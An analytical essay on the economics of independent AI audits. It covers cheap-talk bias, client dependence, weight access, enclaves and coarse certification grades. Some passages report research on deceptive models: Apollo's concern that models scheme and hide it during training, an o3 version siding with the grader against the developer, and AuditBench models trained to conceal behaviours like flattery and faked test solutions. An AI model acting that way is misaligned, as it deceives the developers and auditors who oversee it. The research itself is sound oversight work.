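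Strausz also doubts the American ban on accounting firms selling consulting to the companies they audit, which followed the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, because the ban takes away future profits that an auditor would lose if it lied. But he notes that Andersen allegedly received lucrative consulting contracts in return for favourable audits. In the honesty condition, consulting income adds to π if it disappears when readers lose trust, but to g if the audited company can cancel it after a harsh report.

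### An auditor that only wants to look well informed

Reputation can distort reports even when the auditor has nothing to gain from leniency. In *Reputational cheap talk* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen study an expert who cares only about appearing well informed. Readers see the expert's report, later learn the truth, and judge the expert by comparing the two.

Suppose a system is either safe or dangerous, and the auditor's evidence has a reliability of 0.4, meaning that it reveals the truth in 40% of cases and is right by chance in half of the rest. The evidence is therefore right 70% of the time. Everyone initially believes the system is 80% likely to be safe. If the auditor then finds evidence of danger, it puts the chance of danger at about 37%. "Safe" is still the report more likely to prove right, so the auditor says "safe". It would have said the same after reassuring evidence, so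 readers learn nothing from the report.

In this example, the auditor reports truthfully only if the shared belief that the system is safe lies between 30% and 70%. More generally, the probability assigned to either "safe" or "unsafe" must not exceed the accuracy of the auditor's evidence. An auditor may therefore suppress a warning when confidence in a system is high, which is when readers would learn the most from the warning.

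More detailed evidence doesn't lead to much more detailed reports. In a companion article, *Professional advice* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen let both the evidence and the truth vary continuously, and find that an equilibrium can have at most two distinct messages. The expert can tell readers which way its evidence points, but not how strongly. If the shared belief is very concentrated, the expert can't even tell them the direction. Crawford and Sobel's bands come from a conflict of interest over what readers should believe, whereas this expert has no stake in readers' decisions. A charity or a government institute that took no money from developers could therefore still produce coarse reports.

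Adding more auditors may not help if they report in turn. If readers initially see a 50% chance that the system is safe, and each auditor's evidence is independently right 70% of the time, two reports of "safe" raise that chance to 84%. The third auditor will then say "safe" whatever it finds, and so will every auditor after it. Readers will still see a 16% chance that the system is unsafe, however many favourable reports they collect. *Conformity and Competition in Financial Certification* (Mariano, 2007) similarly finds that a certifier worried about its reputation may ignore its own evidence and follow public information.

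These models assume that readers eventually learn the truth. For many AI risks they may not, and they can then judge a report only against what they already believed. If a system is 80% likely to be safe, an auditor that is right 90% of the time will find it safe 74% of the time, while one that is right 70% of the time will do so 62% of the time. A finding of "safe" therefore makes an auditor look more competent, which strengthens the pressure to conform to what readers already believe.

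Ottaviani and Sørensen find that an expert that knows its own ability may exaggerate rather than play safe if readers expect it to report its overall estimate, since abler experts tend to hold more extreme views. In *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information* (2025), Vong finds that readers ignore the expert only when their prior information is of middling quality, and that very informative prior information can improve communication. In the laboratory study *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found some support for the basic prediction. People reported more truthfully when the truth was more uncertain, though their behaviour also departed from the theory in two respects.

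### Few developers, few auditors, few failures

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit firms avoid depending on any single client for a "material" share of their revenue. They set no figure for AI, but suggest that it may need a higher limit than the 10% or 15% of annual fees typical in other fields, because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that worked only for five developers of equal size would get 20% of its revenue from each. It would have to earn at least half its revenue elsewhere to keep each developer's share within 10%, or at least a quarter to keep it within 15%.

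The honesty condition gives a rough idea of what such a limit achieves. Suppose a developer provides a share s of the auditor's profit and would leave for good after a harsh report with probability r. A harsh report then costs the auditor s × r of its future profit on average. A softened report keeps the client but puts the whole future at risk with probability d. Honesty pays only if

s × r ≤ d

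If r is one-half, the chance of exposure must be at least 10% for a client that provides 20% of profit, and at least 5% for a client that provides 10%. If the chance of exposure is only 1%, no client can safely provide more than 2% of profit, which is far below any of the usual limits.

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the auditor's future profit. Higher fees help keep Strausz's certifier honest because the bribe is a separate sum. Here the reward for leniency is a share of the same future fees, so raising them increases the temptation and the penalty together. Limiting the share of revenue that comes from one developer does work, but that share may understate what the auditor could lose if other developers hear about a harsh report and leave as well. The limit also doesn't reduce the auditor's dependence on developers for access.

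### Whether the incidents of 2026 made exposure more likely

A defender of reputation could reply that exposure is no longer unlikely. METR published its review of the Hugging Face break-in within weeks, and California's new law protects whistleblowers at registered auditors. An auditor that softened a report today might reasonably fear an investigation or a leak.

But an incident that embarrasses a developer doesn't necessarily expose its auditor. Readers would also need a published audit that covered the failure and a way to find out what the auditor knew at the time. If serious incidents became five times as common, so that 10% of overrated systems had one, but investigators traced only a tenth of them to something the auditor had played down, d would still be 1%. A leak of the auditor's working papers would raise d more directly, because it could reveal a gap between the evidence and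 the report even if no incident had occurred. Rules that require auditors to keep those papers and show them to an oversight body would have a similar effect.

Publicity may also increase the gain from softening a report. Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash over incidents could lead developers to hide safety information and assessors to tone down their conclusions. If a harsh report does a developer twice as much damage as before, and the developer is willing to do twice as much to avoid it, d must double to keep the auditor as honest as it was.

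Incidents could do more good by making readers less confident that a system is safe. If they lower the shared belief in safety from 80% to 60%, the auditor whose evidence is right 70% of the time no longer has a reason to suppress a warning. After seeing evidence of danger, it would put the chance of danger at 61%, so reporting danger would also give it the best chance of being right. If further incidents pushed the belief in safety below 30%, the same auditor would report danger even when its evidence pointed to safety.

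## How access to model weights changes what the auditor reports

An auditor whose evidence is right 70% of the time may suppress a warning when readers are 80% sure that a system is safe. If deeper access made its evidence right 90% of the time, the auditor would put the chance of danger at 69% after the same finding and would report the danger. But better evidence doesn't always produce a better report, because readers may have reason to distrust a very detailed finding and the developer can withdraw access.

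### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into the types below. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the values it computes while processing a particular input.

| Type of access | What the auditor gets | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to its own queries | Scores on test questions, and harmful answers found by trial and error |
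| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each word | The same, with a better guide to which inputs to try |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of it | Calculated attacks, internal mechanisms, and abilities that return after retraining |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The same, with a copy to keep |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and internal test results | Flaws in how the developer built and tested the system |

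An auditor limited to queries has to guess which of a vast number of inputs might cause a failure. It can't test the model separately from the filters around it, and a developer that knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would make a harmful answer more likely. It can also retrain the model briefly to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues' list shows that the auditor can run these white-box tests on machines the developer controls, without receiving a copy of the weights.

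Training records also help the auditor learn how a model came to behave as it does, which the released model may not show. MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo Research for outside assessments of whole training runs. At the first level, the auditor tests intermediate versions of the model. At the next, it also examines the training data and the model's behaviour during training, and at the last it reviews how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo worries that a model may start scheming partway through training and learn to hide it before release. In one of Apollo's tests on versions of OpenAI's o3, an early version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late version did so 87% of the time. This shows how much behaviour can change during a run, but because the rate rose, it doesn't show that warning signs vanish before release.

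In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had only query access and a few documents. The following year, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, for which it received internal documents and written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. The four companies in METR's 2026 pilot then let it read their models' raw reasoning. Most of the new access has been to records, reasoning and staff, with much less to weights.

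An auditor can also get records without the model. The reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

### How much deeper access helps

The best-known test of access is a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. This is weak evidence about weights in particular, because the training data may have made the difference. Also, only one team had the lesser access. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team.

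In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

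With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. No tool helped much on the hardest models.

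The investigator's poor use of its tools was part of the problem. One tool showed that a model was processing the format of programming problems, which pointed directly to the model's habit of faking solutions to pass tests. The investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the habit. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same access, so these results don't establish the most that access can contribute. They suggest that an auditor without suitable methods gains little from seeing inside the model.

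Goyal and colleagues tested whether more queries or more computing power could make up for less access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks and varied each resource. In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This task concerns the average of the model's outputs, which the auditor can estimate from the outputs alone.

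In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final classification did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Auditors that saw more of the model's layers did better, because a false answer is harder to disguise there.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no view of the internals, 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Access to more layers added almost nothing on average. An auditor with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on but averaged only 0.67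 on new kinds, and for some of these, more access lowered the score. An auditor of a frontier model doesn't know in advance what kind of deception to look for, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well it would do.

Queries can be enough to audit a small system. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had GPT-6 Astra examine networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients. Astra did as well by querying the networks as by reading their weights, provided it could run calculations. In a follow-up, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), they planted one flaw in each of 24 models trained on data from real stroke patients. Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs using only queries. It also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, though many of the reported problems were real but minor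 features.

Those models had 25 inputs, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. A frontier model accepts almost any text, and nobody can list all the ways it might fail. Weight access therefore probably matters more for hidden behaviour and deception than for average performance, but nobody has measured how much it raises the reliability of an actual frontier audit. Even good access doesn't solve how to predict a model's behaviour outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research warns that results may reveal little beyond the specific settings tested.

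### Better evidence allows a finer report

If access raises the reliability q of the auditor's evidence, the same bias b matters less, because the number of bands in a cheap-talk report depends on the ratio b/q. The table shows the effect of raising q while b stays at 0.05.

| Reliability q | Most bands possible | Share of the auditor's knowledge that reaches readers | Readers' remaining variance |
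|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 63% | 0.070 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 73% | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 79% | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 81% | 0.016 |

The number of bands rises only when q passes 0.2 and 0.6. Above 0.6, better evidence still makes each band more informative, but a fourth band would require a smaller bias.

Readers can make full use of an auditor's report only if they know roughly how reliable its evidence is. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier developers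 and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor would take so little on trust that it could rule out any significant deception by the developer. In the model, a higher level means a higher q. The levels don't measure the auditor's bias, so a report at AAL-4 could still be vague if the auditor badly wanted to please the developer.

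### When an auditor that knows less can say more

As the earlier example with ten steps showed, an auditor can sometimes give a more detailed report if its evidence is less detailed.

To see where the limit lies, divide the scale into K equal cells and suppose the auditor learns only which cell contains θ. Its best estimate is the cell's midpoint, and it wants readers to believe a value b higher. If it tells the truth, readers miss that value by b. If it names the next cell up, their estimate rises by 1/K, so they miss it by 1/K − b. The auditor has no reason to exaggerate if

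b ≤ 1/K − b

which means

K ≤ 1/(2b)

With b = 0.05, K can be at most 10, the number of steps in that example. Readers' remaining variance is then 0.0008 and their typical error is 0.03. When an auditor that knows the exact level reports three bands, the variance is 0.016 and the typical error is 0.13.

This no longer works with an eleventh cell, because the midpoints are then only 0.091 apart and an auditor that wants to add 0.05 does better by naming the next cell up. To remain credible, it has to merge cells into groups. Unless it picks its reports partly at random, it can distinguish at most four groups, which contain one, two, three and five cells from the bottom up. Readers' variance rises to 0.010, twelve times what it was with ten cells.

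This isn't an argument for refusing auditors access to weights. The auditor in the example always places the system in the correct cell, whereas an auditor limited to queries is more likely to have noisy evidence, which makes reports worse. If the test identifies the correct cell with reliability q and otherwise picks one at random, the auditor's estimates for neighbouring cells are only q/K apart. The condition becomes K ≤ q/(2b). With b = 0.05, these are the results for detailed evidence and for the largest number of cells that the auditor can report truthfully:

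| Reliability q | Readers' variance, detailed evidence | Cells | Readers' variance, cells only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.063 | 6 | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 0.030 | 9 | 0.017 |

An auditor with detailed evidence at q = 0.9 still informs readers better than one that sees only cells at q = 0.6. The best result in the table comes from deep access that yields only a classification. For example, a developer could let an auditor's program examine the weights and return one of nine grades.

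Readers must also know that the auditor saw only the grade. Suppose they believe whichever of the ten cells the auditor reports, but the auditor has secretly learned that the safety level is 0.28 and wants them to estimate 0.33. Readers would estimate 0.25 if it reported the true cell and 0.35 if it reported the next one up. Since 0.35 is closer to 0.33, it reports the higher cell. It would do the same for any system in the upper half of its cell, except in the top cell, which has none above it. If readers suspect this, they stop believing the ten grades, and the report can again support only three bands.

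An auditor that has seen only a grade therefore benefits from proving it. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose their access so that readers could judge how thorough an audit was. The benefit to the auditor is another reason for disclosure, but saying only that it had "limited access" would not be enough. Readers would need to know exactly what the auditor received from the test, and that it had not learned more from staff conversations or leaked results.

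### A test in which neither side sees everything

An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface has to send its questions to the developer, which could then train on them. If the developer sent the weights to the evaluator instead, it would risk losing its most valuable asset. The double-blind evaluation that AVERI and Google ran in the summer of 2026 shows how technology might help with both problems.

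MINT Research explains how AVERI and Google avoided both. Each side put its secret material into an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Before anything ran, both sides had to approve the code and agree on who would receive the results. Some of the code was also secret, so the designers let each side hide sections limited to approved operations, none of which could reach the network. The hardware then attested to which code was running. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A second evaluation, with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used the institute's own secret questions.

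AVERI still got only the model's answers, so it had query access with better protection against a developer preparing for the test. But an enclave that releases only agreed results could in principle run tests on the weights and prove that the auditor saw nothing else. That arrangement would come close to the example with nine grades.

The pilot did not provide that proof. Google could not rebuild its model entirely from public components, so some of the code remained uninspected. Google's services also signed and checked the hardware's attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google to some extent. The test ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many. The designers put the computing overhead below 5% and said that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

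### Access as leverage

Deeper access may strengthen an auditor's reason to please the developer, because the auditor has more to lose. Suppose each one-unit increase in the rating raises the auditor's chance of keeping its access by 0.2, and the auditor's weight on accuracy, λ, is 1. If query access is worth 0.2 to the auditor, the incentive κ is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the bias is 0.02. If employee-level access is worth 0.9, κ is 0.18 and the bias is 0.09.

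Suppose also that deeper access raises q from 0.5 to 0.9. The ratio b/q rises from 0.04 to 0.1, and the number of possible bands falls from four to two. Readers still learn more, because the two bands are based on much better evidence. The variance that remains after they read the report falls from 0.066 to 0.041. The bias would have to reach about 0.18 to cancel the whole gain, which would mean deeper access was worth nine times as much to the auditor as query access. So the risk of leverage is usually a poor reason to refuse deeper access, provided readers know about the bias and allow for it.

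Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over outside evaluators' publications, according to two people familiar with the talks. Both companies had endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence the month before. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

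One proposal under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Applied to individual staff, this would protect trade secrets. If it applied to a whole evaluation organisation, all of that organisation's frontier work could come from a single developer. The client's share s would then be 1 in the earlier condition for honesty, s × r ≤ d. If a harsh report had a 50% chance of ending the relationship (r), honesty would be in the auditor's interest only if the chance of exposure (d) was at least 50%.

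METR's record is evidence against the simplest version of this worry. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. But METR is the best-known evaluator in the field, and a company would attract attention if it dropped METR after a critical review, so METR has more protection than a new firm looking for its first contract.

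A legal right to access would make the auditor less dependent on the developer's goodwill. MINT Research notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The auditor would still depend on the developer's goodwill if the developer could choose which qualified evaluator to admit.

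### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's pilot in February and March 2026 was the broadest assessment of companies' internal models so far. METR examined whether AI agents inside the four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm, and surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI. In its redaction statement, METR said that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers could not verify this, but METR would have risked its reputation by making a false statement.

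In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further and admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic can influence Faculty's fee, its other sales and its access.

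Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

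Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

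Extending trust gradually is sensible, but SecureBio is reviewing a report by Anthropic, which will also decide whether to promote SecureBio. If SecureBio believes a favourable review will improve its chances, the prospect of promotion works like a contingent fee, even if Anthropic never intends it to. Fixed criteria for promotion, published in advance and unrelated to the findings, would reduce the problem.

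OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Each evaluator gets the materials its assessment needs. Goodfire will study the models' internals. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models might work covertly against their developers. Apollo will see intermediate versions of models, training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which covers much of what it had asked for in its proposal on training runs.

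Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may therefore know of a problem that it isn't allowed to describe. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers learn more this way than they did from METR's pilot, in which a company could withdraw unnoticed.

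## When coarse grades are chosen on purpose

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI may force it to leave out findings, but other auditors leave out detail by choice. Bias can limit an auditor to broad grades, but even an unbiased auditor may prefer a broad grade to an exact score if it can commit to a grading rule before seeing the evidence. A coarse report therefore doesn't prove bias. An auditor may choose a coarse report to increase its profits or to benefit the public.

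### A certificate for everyone

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier with no competitors. Suppose a seller knows its product's safety level θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers can't see θ, so they pay what they expect the product to be worth. The certifier announces a flat fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and the seller then decides whether to apply.

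The certifier could charge 0.5 and give every applicant the same certificate, which would tell buyers nothing about quality. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is the worst possible, it sells for 0, while a certified one sells for the average of 0.5. Every seller is then just willing to pay the fee, including the best, whose product would otherwise be taken for the worst. The certifier collects 0.5 from each of them, which is the whole average value of the products.

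The certifier would earn much less by selling exact scores at a flat fee. Its best fee would be 0.25, which only sellers above 0.5 would pay. The seller at 0.5 would be undecided because it would keep 0.25 after paying the fee and could also sell for 0.25 without a certificate, since that is the average value of the uncertified products. The certifier would earn 0.125 per seller, a quarter of what it earns from the empty certificate.

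In Lizzeri's general result, the certifier reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard. The few products that fall short give buyers a reason to distrust any uncertified product.

This result assumes that buyers suspect an uncertified product of being worse than average. If they took it to be average, it would sell for 0.5 without a certificate, and nobody would pay for one. Their suspicion makes sense only if sellers know how good their products are, which AI developers may not. The result also assumes that the certifier keeps to its rule, faces no rivals and charges everyone the same.

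Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that the certifier's reason to use coarse grades depends on the flat fee. If the certifier can charge by grade, it can publish every θ exactly and charge each seller θ, which again averages 0.5. With a flat fee, it can earn that much only by pooling weak sellers with strong ones, so that all of them are willing to pay the same. American reformers proposed flat fees for rating agencies after the 2008 crisis. Such a rule can remove a reason to inflate ratings, but on this reasoning it would also lead a profit-maximising certifier to issue vaguer certificates, with no loss of profit.

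Pollrich and Strausz find that the lost detail does no economic harm in a market where every sale should go ahead whatever the quality. However, some AI systems may be too dangerous to release, and regulators need the detail to identify them.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Suppose a rival in the example offers exact scores for a fee of 0.1. Every seller with quality above 0.1 would switch, because the original certificate leaves it with nothing after the fee. Only the worst tenth would remain, and their certificate would be worth 0.05. In Goel and Thakor's model, competition can have the opposite effect. More AI auditors would probably lead to more detailed disclosure if they competed to distinguish good systems, and less if they competed to please developers.

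### Leaving room for middling developers

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) show in *Coarse Grades* that a certifier that cares only about informing the public may also choose coarse grades. Their certifier measures quality exactly and wants readers' estimates of it to be as accurate as possible. Sellers know their own quality and can decline to take part, and applying takes each of them time and trouble worth c.

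If c = 0.4 and quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, only sellers above 0.8 apply when the certifier publishes exact scores. A seller at 0.5 stays away because readers estimate uncertified products at 0.4, and an exact score would raise their estimate by only 0.1. Suppose the certifier adds a plain "pass" for everything between 0.4 and 0.8 and still publishes exact scores above that. Readers then estimate a pass at 0.6 and an uncertified product at 0.2. The difference of 0.4 just covers the cost, so the seller at 0.5 applies.

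The table compares this mixed scheme with exact scores and with a pass mark of 0.5. Without certification, readers' variance would be 0.083.

| Grading | Who applies if c = 0.2 | Readers' variance | Who applies if c = 0.4 | Readers' variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Above 0.4 | 0.005 | Above 0.8 | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail | Above 0.5 | 0.021 | Above 0.5 | 0.021 |
| Pass, with exact scores at the top | Above 0.2 | 0.001 | Above 0.4 | 0.011 |

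Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that when applying is costly, the best scheme is always a simple pass mark or a pass with exact scores at the top, never exact grading throughout. A simple pass mark can be best when most products are poor and applying is expensive. When most products are good, coarse grades can attract applicants even if applying costs so much that nobody would do it for an exact score. Several letter grades may be best if readers already expect more from some sellers than from others.

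The certifier has to commit to coarse grades before sellers apply. Once they have applied, it knows their exact scores and would inform readers better by publishing them. If sellers expected it to do that, the middling ones would not apply.

Environmental labels fit the theory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, and only five gave exact scores or more than a few levels, whereas all five mandatory labels did. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard, while its mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the energy use and expected cost. Five mandatory labels is a small sample, and governments may have required labels on those subjects partly because they are easy to measure.

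AI audits have mostly been voluntary, so the need to keep developers willing to take part could explain some of the audits' vagueness. METR was reluctant to compare the companies in its pilot. We would expect that from a grader worried about participation, but also from an auditor that wanted to stay on good terms with the companies.

The theory also assumes that sellers know their scores in advance. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite work by Rosar and Schulte on applicants who fear that a test will worsen their public image. A pass-fail test is often best here too, in this case one with no false positives, because applicants are then willing to risk taking it.

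### Keeping the client from aiming at the line

An auditor may also be vague with the company it audits. Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, models an auditor who can refuse to approve a client's figures. The client's manager wants to value an asset as highly as possible. Only the auditor knows the right value, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 9. Approving a wrong figure reduces the auditor's payoff by the square of the error, and refusing reduces it by 1, so the auditor approves any figure within 1 of the right value.

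Truthful but vague guidance works better than either revealing the right value or staying silent. If the auditor reveals the value, the manager adds 1 and gets approval, which leaves the auditor no better off than if it had refused. If the auditor stays silent, the manager gambles on 8 and usually fails.

| What the auditor reveals | What the manager reports | Share approved | Auditor's average loss |
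|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | 1 more than that value | 100% | 1.00 |
| Nothing | 8 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Whether it is in 1–2, 2–5 or 5–9 | 2, 4 or 8 | 62.5% | 0.58 |
| Which of five equal ranges it is in | 1 above the bottom of the range | 100% | 0.25 |

Matsuno shows that equal ranges are best when all values are equally likely. The last row, with ranges 1.6 wide, follows from that result. The manager doesn't risk reporting more than 1 above the bottom of the range, because the true value might be at the bottom.

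Over 99% of American public companies get a clean audit opinion, and Matsuno suggests that auditors' vague guidance to clients may be part of the reason. An auditor is more independent if it loses less by refusing, and a more independent auditor sometimes tells the client less. Vagueness from a very independent auditor therefore doesn't show that the client has influenced it.

A developer could aim at the threshold of a safety test in the same way. If the auditor says only that the model's safeguards are weak on biology, the developer learns what to improve but has no target to aim at. The argument applies most directly when the developer needs the auditor's approval, for example to satisfy an insurer. It concerns what the auditor tells the developer during the audit, and can justify a vague public report only if publishing the detail would reveal next year's test.

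### What a pass mark does to effort

A target just above the line isn't always harmful, since a developer may make its system safer to reach it. Suppose safety levels start out evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a developer's gain equals the rise in readers' estimate of its system's safety. If each unit of real improvement costs 0.8, exact scores lead every developer to improve to 1. With a pass mark at 0.5, developers below the mark improve just enough to reach it and the others don't improve, so the average safety level is only 0.625.

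If improvement costs 1.5 per unit, exact scores give developers no reason to improve, because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1. The pass mark still works, because passing raises readers' estimate of a system's safety from about 0.05 to about 0.64. Every developer that starts above about 0.11 finds it worthwhile to reach the mark, and the average safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.58. A pass mark can therefore be the better choice when safety is expensive to improve, although it gives developers no reason to go beyond the mark.

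Harbaugh and Rasmusen leave effort out of their model, but they cite a 2010 study by Dubey and Geanakoplos in which students who care about status work hardest under letter grades, because they have to compete for a limited number of good grades.

A certificate that every seller gets doesn't reward effort. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose their quality. They found that a certifier raises quality, but not to the level sellers would choose if buyers could see it. According to McClure, in *Albano and Lizzeri (2001)*, quality falls short because sellers don't receive the full benefit of each improvement.

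*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that when producers can bribe the certifier, noisy disclosure can make an honest certificate more attractive to producers of good products. This can protect the certifier from bribes and lead producers to invest more than they would under full disclosure.

The height of the pass mark also matters. *Misleading Labeling and Product Quality* (Lee, 2022) considers labels such as "natural", which a seller either uses or doesn't. Courts often ask whether such a label would mislead a reasonable consumer. Suppose a court allowed the label only on products at least as good as buyers expect from it, and quality were spread evenly from 0 to 1. If products above 0.5 carried the label, buyers would expect 0.75, so the court would raise the mark to 0.75. Buyers would then expect 0.875, and the mark would keep rising until only a perfect product qualified.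 Almost no sellers would use the label, so they would have little reason to improve their products.

Lee therefore wants courts to punish only labels that mislead buyers badly. A "low risk" grade for AI would have the same problem if auditors were liable whenever a system was less safe than the average for its grade, because some systems in any grade are below average.

### Attackers, trade secrets and readers

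An auditor may discover that a particular way of phrasing a request gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. Publishing the phrasing would help attackers until the developer fixed the flaw. This is a good reason to withhold the phrasing but usually a weaker reason to withhold the score, because the auditor could report that the model gave dangerous help in 30 of 1,000 attempts without describing any of them. An exact score could still guide attackers if it showed which model or subject had the weakest safeguards.

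Developers also fear readers who mean no harm. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue that a company that documents its system's limitations shows its weaknesses to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that publishes little avoids this exposure. They want independent certification to give buyers a signal they can trust. Keeping details from competitors can protect legitimate trade secrets, such as a training method, but keeping them from regulators and plaintiffs is harder to defend, since they may be best placed to get a known danger fixed. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that certifiers in other industries, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential.

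Some readers may also be unable to use a detailed report. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two companies that can each sell either an ordinary AI model or a more reliable one that is slower and costs more to run. Certificates in this market are truthful, but only some users understand them, and the others notice only price and speed.

Suppose reliability is worth 1 to a user and the delay reduces the reliable model's value by 0.3. If 20% of users understand the certificate, users on average value the reliable model at 0.1 less than the ordinary one. If 60% understand it, they value the reliable model at 0.3 more. Suppose also that the reliable model costs 0.1 more per user to run and that users are moderately attached to their current provider (0.5 in the same units). The reliable model's maker then earns 0.19 if 20% of users understand the certificate and 0.32 if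 60% do, before the fixed costs of building and certifying the model. Each company would earn 0.25 if both sold the ordinary model, so neither has a reason to offer the reliable one when only 20% of users understand the certificate.

These figures illustrate a mechanism in an unreviewed preprint and are not evidence about real users. Zhang and colleagues assume that some users can't follow a certificate, and they don't compare coarse grades with fine ones, so their model can't show that simpler grades would help.

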